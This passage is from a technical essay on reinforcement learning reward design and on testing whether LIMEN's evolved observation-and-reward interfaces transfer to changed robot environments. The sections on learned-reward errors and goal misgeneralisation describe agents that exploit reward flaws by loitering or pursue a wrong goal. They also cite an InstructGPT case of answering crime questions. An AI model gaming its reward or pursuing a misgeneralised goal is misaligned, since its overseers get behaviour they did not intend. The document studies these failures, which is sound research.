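In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that human experts make this kind of mistake too. They asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for a small version of Singh and colleagues' hungry-and-thirsty animal. In 53% of cases, the optimal policy for the expert's reward was not the intended behaviour. The experts tended to grade each action by how good it was in its state, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of the grades. A grade of 1 out of 10 is fair for facing the pyramid, but 80 such grades add up to far more than the grade for the pickup.

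The same study found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward to their algorithm or its settings. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards for this task under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. Even on this tiny grid, the rankings of the rewards under different set-ups were largely uncorrelated. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), designers can also overfit a reward to training time, because they probably train for longer with the final reward than they did while tuning it. Jaswal and colleagues did this on the gridworld tasks.

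Inverse reward design wouldn't detect the problem. It assumes that the designer's reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment, and the follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates this assumption. If the method modelled the agent as a perfect planner, it would infer from LIMEN's reward that the designer wants the robot to stand and look at pyramids. To avoid this error, it would need a model of the weak learner for which the reward was selected.

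The warning sign here is a reward curve that keeps rising after F has stopped. F may then fall, or it may stay flat while episodes get longer, so time to success is worth plotting too. Checkpoint selection can limit the damage, but only if it is based on F. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that keeping the checkpoint with the highest training reward was among the few design choices that clearly helped, but with a reward like this one, that rule would select the checkpoint that earns the most by loitering.

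### Errors that optimisation finds in a learned reward

A reward learned from data can be accurate on average and still produce a very poor policy. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. The main cause is that training the agent changes which states it visits, so the reward's accuracy on the original data is no longer relevant.

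Suppose a learned reward is exact everywhere except in one state, where it is too high by 10, and that this state makes up 0.1% of the data. The average error is only 0.01, but an agent that finds the state and can stay there collects the extra 10 on every step. Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but in this example even 0.01 isn't low enough.

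RoboReward made this kind of error when it gave full marks for moving the wrong object. Its average accuracy on recorded videos did little to reveal the problem, because few of those videos came from a policy optimized for high scores.

Interface transfer is more vulnerable to such errors than fine-tuning. A penalty on large changes from the starting model, like the one Wu and colleagues used, limits how much a fine-tuned policy can exploit a flaw. A policy that starts from random weights has no trustworthy starting point to stay close to, and the reward must also correctly score all its early bad behaviour.

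Here too the reward curve rises while F stalls or falls, and the two often diverge early if the agent happens to find a flaw in the learned reward. One can check for this by having a person or a reliable program score states that the new policy visits, then measuring the learned reward's error on those states. If the error is much larger than on the original data, the reward needs new training examples, and training the policy further will only make things worse.

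### A correct reward and a policy with the wrong goal

In the opposite failure, the reward still describes the task, but the policy has learned something else. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the five-cell corridor, φ reports the positions of both the agent and the goal, and the goal stays in cell 5 throughout training. Walking to the goal and walking right then earn the same reward. If the policy learns to walk right, it will look correct until the goal moves to cell 1 and the agent walks to the wrong end.

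Langosco and colleagues named this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and produced it in agents trained on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Procgen's designers varied the levels to make agents generalise, but agents still pursued the wrong goal after slight changes to the games. More varied training reduced the problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the failure can occur either when the training environments are too uniform or when something in them correlates with the intended goal during training but not later.

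A little variety in the training levels may not prevent goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the goal is on the right in 99% of training levels and on the left in the rest. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the goal returns 0.9 in every level. Always walking right returns 0.9 in most levels and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.891. A learner that only has to get within 1% of the best average can therefore settle on always walking right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a different training objective, which minimises the policy's largest shortfall from the best possible return in any level. Always walking right falls short by 0.9 when the goal is on the left, so even an approximate solution rules it out. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately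 minimises the largest expected shortfall. In its gridworld experiments, training on randomly drawn levels produced the failure. Methods that look for levels with a large shortfall resisted it better, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest shortfall. Neither the objective nor these methods help if the goal is never on the left during training.

Interface transfer fixes this failure when the two goals earn different rewards in the target task. When the goal is in cell 1, walking right earns nothing, so a new policy has to learn something else. Starting from random weights helps here because an agent that presses buttons at random reaches cell 1 after 14 presses on average. An old policy that still presses left 1% of the time reaches it in about one episode in 10,000, so fine-tuning has almost no reward to learn from. This is an exception to the advice to try fine-tuning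 first, and a quick check of what the old policy does in the target task is enough to identify it.

Retraining does not fix the failure if the target has the same coincidence as the source. In a nine-cell corridor with the goal still at the right end, a new agent may again learn to walk right. Its reward curve and F will both look perfect, but the problem will return the next time the goal moves. Retraining also does not help if φ leaves out the goal's position, because the policy cannot tell the two situations apart.

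When the old policy runs in a target environment that exposes the wrong goal, F and the true reward both fall, whereas in the earlier failures the reward stayed high. Both also fall if the policy is incompetent in the new environment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates these two causes because they need different remedies. Its example is an agent that plans using a learned model of the environment. A better model reduces incompetence, but if the agent has learned the wrong idea of what is rewarding, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

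It can be hard to tell whether the reward or the policy is at fault. The same paper reports a conjecture, which Shah and colleagues discussed in 2022, about InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human judgements. The model gave competent answers to questions its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. On this view, the reward was fine and the model had learned the wrong goal from it. If so, adding such questions to the training and reusing the same reward should fix the behaviour. If the reward itself scores those answers above refusals, more training on it will make the model give them more readily. Scoring some of the bad answers and some refusals with the original reward would show which explanation is right.

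## Testing whether an interface has transferred

A retrained agent's low score in a new environment can have several causes, and a fairly good score can be just as hard to explain. The main experiment on transferring a whole interface has this problem.

### LIMEN's interfaces under changed dynamics

Jaswal and colleagues took the best interface LIMEN had found for each robot task and changed the simulated conditions. For each change, they trained five new policies from random weights, using the same number of steps as in the source (25 million for the four-legged robot and 15 million for the arm).

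| Change | Success in the source | Success after the change | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1: pushes twice as strong | 50.3% | 17.8% | 35% |
| Go1: more frequent pushes | 50.3% | 10.3% | 20% |
| Panda: target moves 1.5 times as fast | 53.9% | 45.1% | 84% |
| Panda: target follows a larger path | 53.9% | 29.9% | 55% |

They write that performance "degrades continuously" and does not collapse to zero, and they infer that the interfaces retain some of the task's structure. But they tried only one size of each change, so their results can't show whether the decline is gradual. They also don't say how much larger the path was or how much more often the pushes came.

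For the four-legged robot, a score above zero is weak evidence that the interface transferred. Agents given raw observations and a reward only for success reached about 7% under the original pushes, so 10.3% may be close to what an agent can manage without a designed interface. The arm's 29.9% looks like stronger evidence, because agents with the same plain interface scored 0% in the source.

The drop from faster motion may be mostly noise. When the researchers had retrained the same arm interface with ten seeds under the original conditions, it scored 45%, almost exactly what it scored here with the faster target. The chart in the journal version also labels its curves with different numbers from the text, 46% for the original speed and 43% for the faster one, which would mean the arm retained 93% of its success. The shares for the other three changes hardly differ between the chart and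 the text.

The larger problem is that every agent in this experiment used the transferred interface, so it has no comparison in the target. Fine-tuning a policy trained in the source would show whether reusing the interface was better than the usual approach. Training with the plain interface would show how much an agent can learn there without LIMEN. A new LIMEN search under the changed conditions would show how much of the lost success was recoverable. Twice the force for the same length of time gives the robot roughly twice the speed and four times the kinetic energy to absorb. It must still keep its average displacement under 10 cm, so perhaps no interface would raise success far above 17.8%.

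*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) proposes a scale for grading evidence of transfer. E0 is a demonstration with no comparison, and E3 is a comparison in which only the transferred item differs and every agent gets the same budget in the target. E4 also reports the number of trials or seeds and a measure of spread. Of the 185 claims graded, 145 reached at least E3 and 15 reached E4. The LIMEN experiment would probably get an E0, since it compares environments, not interfaces. The comparison with other work is loose because one person did most of the grading and the papers were not a random sample. None of the survey's five categories of transferred knowledge is a reward function or an interface, so there is little established practice to copy.

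### Did a constant in the code hurt the arm?

The arm's observation program probably contains a constant for the size of the target's path, which may be why the larger path hurt performance more than the faster motion did. This explanation is easy to check.

Along each axis, the target's position is c + r sin(ωt + ψ), where c is the centre of the path, r its radius, ω its frequency and ψ its starting phase. The simulator gives the program ω and ψ, so the predictions adjust automatically when the target speeds up. The simulator does not supply r, and the code printed in the paper's supplement uses an undefined symbol A in its place. The full program may define A as 0.10 metres, the original radius of the path in the horizontal directions. Reading the released code would settle this. The target's velocity is rω cos(ωt + ψ), so a program could calculate r from it instead of using a constant,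 except when the cosine is near zero.

Suppose A is 10 cm and the new radius is 15 cm (a made-up figure, since the paper doesn't give the real one). The predictions are then wrong by up to 5 cm along an axis, while success requires an average error below 2 cm. That sounds disastrous, but the policy is new and never learned to trust the old predictions. If ê is the predicted distance from the gripper to the target's future position along one axis, and g is the gripper's present position, the correct distance is

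e = (r/A) ê + (r/A − 1)(g − c)

The policy takes both ê and g as inputs, and everything else on the right-hand side is constant, so the first layer of a new network can learn this correction. The correction fails only where the program has clipped a large ê to its maximum value. A wrong constant should therefore slow learning more than it limits the final result. It would do much more harm to an old policy used without retraining.

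The rival explanation is that a larger path is harder to follow. The target's top speed along an axis is rω and its top acceleration is rω². Making the motion 1.5 times as fast multiplies the top speed by 1.5 and the top acceleration by 2.25, while making the path 1.5 times as large multiplies both by 1.5. If the radius grew by a factor of 1.5 or less, the larger path was the less demanding change in this respect, which would favour the constant as the explanation. If the radius doubled, the comparison is weak evidence for either explanation. A larger path also requires the arm to reach further and hold more varied postures.

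Two experiments would separate the explanations:

1. Keep the larger path, set A to the correct radius, and retrain.
2. Keep the original path, set A to the larger radius, and retrain. The predictions are now wrong but the task is no harder than before.

If the constant is the cause, success should rise in the first experiment and fall in the second. If the path itself is the cause, success should not change much in either experiment. The original search for the arm took 3.57 hours for up to 90 training runs, or about two and a half minutes per run. At that rate, each experiment with five seeds should take around 15 minutes on one GPU.

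Other constants in these programs are less worrying. The four-legged robot's program divides the force of a push by 400 newtons, the strongest push in the source environment. Doubling the force doubles this input, but the training code rescales all observations anyway. When checking an interface before reuse, it helps to separate constants that only set a scale from those that describe how the environment behaves.

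### Choosing the changes and the comparisons

In a proper test, researchers write down which conditions will change, and by how much, before they train an agent on them. Otherwise they can too easily report only the changes that went well. Testing three or four sizes of each change, such as 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the original force, would show whether success declines gradually. Some changes should make the old behaviour wrong without making the task harder, as Zheng and colleagues did by reversing the controls. At least one should alter a quantity that the code treats as constant.

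Everything outside the interface has to stay the same, including the actions, the rule for ending an episode and the learning algorithm. The inputs to φ also need checking. He and Xu describe earlier work, partly their own, which found that robot benchmarks can drop or reorder parts of the state without producing an error. A frozen observation program would still run in that case, but on incorrect inputs.

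The next step is to train agents with different combinations of old and new observations, rewards and starting policies. The old ones come from the source. New observations and rewards come from a fresh search in the target, and new policies start from random weights. There are eight possible combinations, but an old policy network usually can't accept new observations, which rules out two of them. The table includes the other six and adds the plain interface as a seventh.

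| Observations | Reward | Starting weights | What the agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Random | Interface transfer |
| New | Old | Random | Reward transfer |
| Old | New | Random | Transfer of the observation mapping alone |
| New | New | Random | The ceiling |
| Old | Old | Old | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Old | New | Old | Fine-tuning with a new reward |
| Raw | Success only | Random | The floor |

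The first four rows show which half of the interface is responsible for a loss. If changing only the reward recovers most of the lost success, the old reward was the problem. If neither change helps alone but both together do, the two halves probably depend on each other. Mixed pairs can also do badly because a search designed each half to work with a different partner. It's fairer to search for a new reward with the old observations held fixed, and for new observations with the old reward held fixed, though this requires two more searches.

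The arm needs one more row, with raw observations and a reward from LIMEN's reward-only search. That combination beat the jointly evolved interface in the source, so it could well be the better one to transfer, but nobody has retrained with it under the changed conditions.

The floor should be stronger than the plain interface in the table, because almost any dense reward will beat a success-only reward on the arm's task. A good test would include a reward that penalises the distance to the target at every step, which is what an engineer would try first, and a few interfaces that a language model writes for the target in one attempt. If these do as well as the transferred interface, the search in the source contributed little. A weak floor can create an apparent benefit. He and Xu cite two studies from 2023 in which carefully tuned agents trained only on the target task matched agents with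 pretrained vision.

### Turning the results into a score

Let T be the success rate with the transferred interface, L the floor and U the ceiling, all measured in the target. A simple transfer score is

(T − L) / (U − L)

The score is 0 if the old interface is no better than the plain one (the floor) and 1 if it is as good as a newly searched one (the ceiling). LIMEN's experiment did not measure the floors or ceilings, so the table combines real success rates with invented floors and ceilings to show how much the score depends on them.

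| Changed condition | Transferred | Floor | Ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, larger path | 29.9% | 0% | 31% | 96% |
| Arm, larger path | 29.9% | 0% | 54% | 55% |
| Go1, more frequent pushes | 10.3% | 0% | 12% | 86% |
| Go1, more frequent pushes | 10.3% | 7% | 12% | 66% |
| Go1, more frequent pushes | 10.3% | 7% | 50% | 8% |

If the ceiling is 31%, the larger path is hard and the old interface handles it almost as well as possible. If the ceiling is 54%, a new search could recover all the performance the arm lost. The second row gives the same 55% as the "share retained" in the original results. Dividing the target score by the source score is equivalent to assuming that the floor is zero and the new task is no harder than the old one.

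The score becomes unstable when the floor and the ceiling are close together. If L is 7% and U is 12%, a two-point change in T moves the score by 40 percentage points. The three success rates should therefore appear next to the score, and the score isn't worth calculating if U and L don't clearly differ.

The ceiling is only the best interface a search found, not a true maximum. Three out of five LIMEN searches on the hardest gridworld task found almost nothing. A score above 1 may mean that the transferred interface is excellent or that the search in the target was unlucky. Taking the best of three searches in the target makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

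### Seeds

The winner of a search usually looks better than it is. The arm's result, for example, dropped from 67% to 45% with fresh seeds. Both the old interface and the newly searched one therefore need retraining with seeds that weren't used to choose them. Otherwise, the comparison favours the new interface.

Five seeds are too few for moderate effects. Suppose the success rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between seeds, which is a guess. The difference between two averages of five seeds then has a standard error of

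√(15²/5 + 15²/5) ≈ 9.5 points

This is larger than the 8.8 points the arm lost when the target sped up. Reducing the standard error to half of that loss would take about two dozen seeds, or roughly an hour of training, per condition.

Training with more seeds measures only how reliably one interface trains. The experiment used the result of one search per robot, which is weak evidence that LIMEN's search generally finds structure that survives a change. A single winner may survive or fail because of one line of code, such as the constant A. A stronger test would run, say, five searches in the source, transfer all five winners, and report how much their results differ.

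### What to measure, and what it costs

Researchers have long measured transfer by the initial gain, the time to reach a threshold and the final performance. Taylor and Stone described these measures in a 2009 survey, and He and Xu still recommend them.

When a new policy is trained on a transferred interface, the initial gain in performance, or jumpstart, should be about zero. In *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers trained a new policy for a simulated ant on a learned set of "concepts" that summarised the ant's observations. The jumpstart was about zero even on tasks they had used to learn the concepts, because the concepts contained no information about how to act. Final performance ranged from 4% better to 23% worse than an ordinary agent's, and the losses probably came from information the concepts left out.

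A clear jumpstart in a test of interface transfer suggests that something besides the interface was transferred, possibly the averages that the training code uses to rescale observations. But for the fine-tuned policies in the comparison, the jumpstart is a real benefit and belongs in the results.

The time to threshold is

min { t : h(t) ≥ τ }

where h(t) is performance after t training steps and τ is a level chosen beforehand. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) uses this definition and evaluates each policy before training and then after every 1% of it, on 50 episodes each time. If the measure is a success rate near 50%, an evaluation on 50 episodes has a standard error of about 7 points, so a policy can cross the threshold by luck. Requiring two evaluations in a row above τ reduces this problem. Some runs will never reach the threshold,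 and their number should be reported, since averaging only the successful runs makes an unreliable interface look fast.

Final success is measured after a fixed number of training steps, but a harder task may take longer to learn. If the learning curves are still rising at 15 million steps, the result reflects learning speed as well as the best achievable performance. Zhu and colleagues also list the transfer ratio, which divides final performance with transfer by final performance without it. This ratio is undefined for the arm if the plain interface scores zero.

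Whether reuse saves training depends on whether training in the source is counted. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which doesn't count it, from strong transfer, which does. A LIMEN search for a robot task can take 90 times as much training as a single run, and someone who already has the interface avoids nearly all of that by reusing it. But running a search in the source for just one target saves nothing, because a search in the target takes about as much training and also produces trained policies. Under strong transfer, reuse starts to save training with the second target.

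Reusing an interface saves little on these robot tasks, where a search takes less than six hours and costs under $4 in language-model fees. A new search is worth running if it gives a noticeably better interface. Reuse is more attractive when the simulator is slow or training has to happen on a real robot.

The full test also takes a modest amount of compute. Running seven kinds of agent with ten seeds each, plus one new search, would take about 6 GPU hours for each change to the arm's task and 10 for each change to the four-legged robot's. Testing all four of the original changes would take about 33 hours, compared with the 36 hours Jaswal and colleagues report for their searches. Running three searches per change, to get a more reliable ceiling, would take about 69 hours in total.

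### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Retraining a policy tests the reward only indirectly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a correct reward can look bad because the learning algorithm failed, and a wrong one can look good because its errors don't matter in the test environment. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent correctly goes to A while it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

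Their alternative, EPIC, measures the distance between two reward functions directly:

1. Remove any potential shaping from each reward by replacing R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. Here S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. A reward that consists only of shaping becomes exactly zero.
2. Choose a coverage distribution, which says how often each possible step (s, a, s′) counts, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards.
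3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones. The calculation doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so the comparison can include transitions that are impossible in the source but may become possible in the target.

The two shaped rewards from the five-cell corridor, the formula and the table, agree on every step in the source. But their EPIC distance is about 0.74, with all combinations of cells and buttons weighted equally, no discounting, and zeros in the table for cell 5. EPIC therefore detects that the table has the old dynamics built in, without anyone having to reverse the controls and train an agent.

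Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, even under new dynamics. If R_A is the true reward and R_B the learned one, the loss is at most

16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the true reward, and K is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to steps that the optimal policies take. The bound is loose. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9 and equal weights, K can be as high as 50, which makes the multiplier of ‖R_A‖₂ D as high as 8,000.

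*STARC* (2023) objects that this is the wrong kind of guarantee, because the loss should be measured relative to the reward an agent could have earned. Suppose two rewards for the corridor both give 100 for jumping from cell 1 to cell 5, which no agent can do. For stepping from cell 4 to cell 5, the first gives +1 and the second gives −1. Their EPIC distance is about 0.01, yet an agent optimizing the first walks to the goal and an agent optimizing the second avoids it. The bound still holds because the impossible jump makes ‖R_A‖₂ large. *STARC* also proves that two rewards can be some distance apart even if they rank all policies in the same order. A large distance is therefore a reason to look more closely and doesn't prove that the reward will fail.

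Choosing the coverage distribution is harder in a robot task than in a corridor task because EPIC's first step evaluates rewards on pairs of randomly drawn states, and most such pairs would require the robot to jump across the room in one time step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with the related problem of comparing rewards when only a few of the possible transitions have been sampled.

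Better distances would still not replace retraining. They are computed without φ, so they would not detect that the wall sensor fails when cell 3 has reversed buttons. They also assign zero distance between a reward and its shaped version, although in the fifty-cell corridor only the shaped one is practical to learn from. Most of the effort in writing a LIMEN reward goes into this kind of shaping.

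It is also unclear what to compare a LIMEN reward with, because the task has a success metric for whole episodes but no true reward for each step. A reward distance is most useful as a check before training, for example to see whether two versions of a reward that agree in the source would disagree in the target.

### Results that would count against the claim

Several results in the target would count against Jaswal and colleagues' claim that the search captured structure of the task:

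- The transferred interface does no better than a reasonable plain interface with the same training budget. If it does worse, this is what He and Xu call negative transfer.
- Interfaces that a language model writes for the target in one attempt do just as well. The transferred interface may then be good, but the search in the source wasn't what made it good.
- New searches in the target find much better interfaces, so the transfer score is low. Most of what the first search found was then specific to the source.
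- The old reward works as well with raw observations as with the old φ. This would support reward transfer but not the broader claim about interfaces.

The tester should decide in advance what counts as "much better", for instance a transfer score below 50% on most of the changes. A drop in success compared with the source counts against the claim only if the ceiling shows that a better interface was possible.

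If a fine-tuned source policy beats every agent trained from random weights, the interface may still have captured the task's structure, but there would be little practical reason to train a new policy from scratch. If correcting the constant A restores the arm's success, the frozen interface failed because of a repairable mistake. The repaired version would then need testing on a different change, because its design would already account for the larger path.
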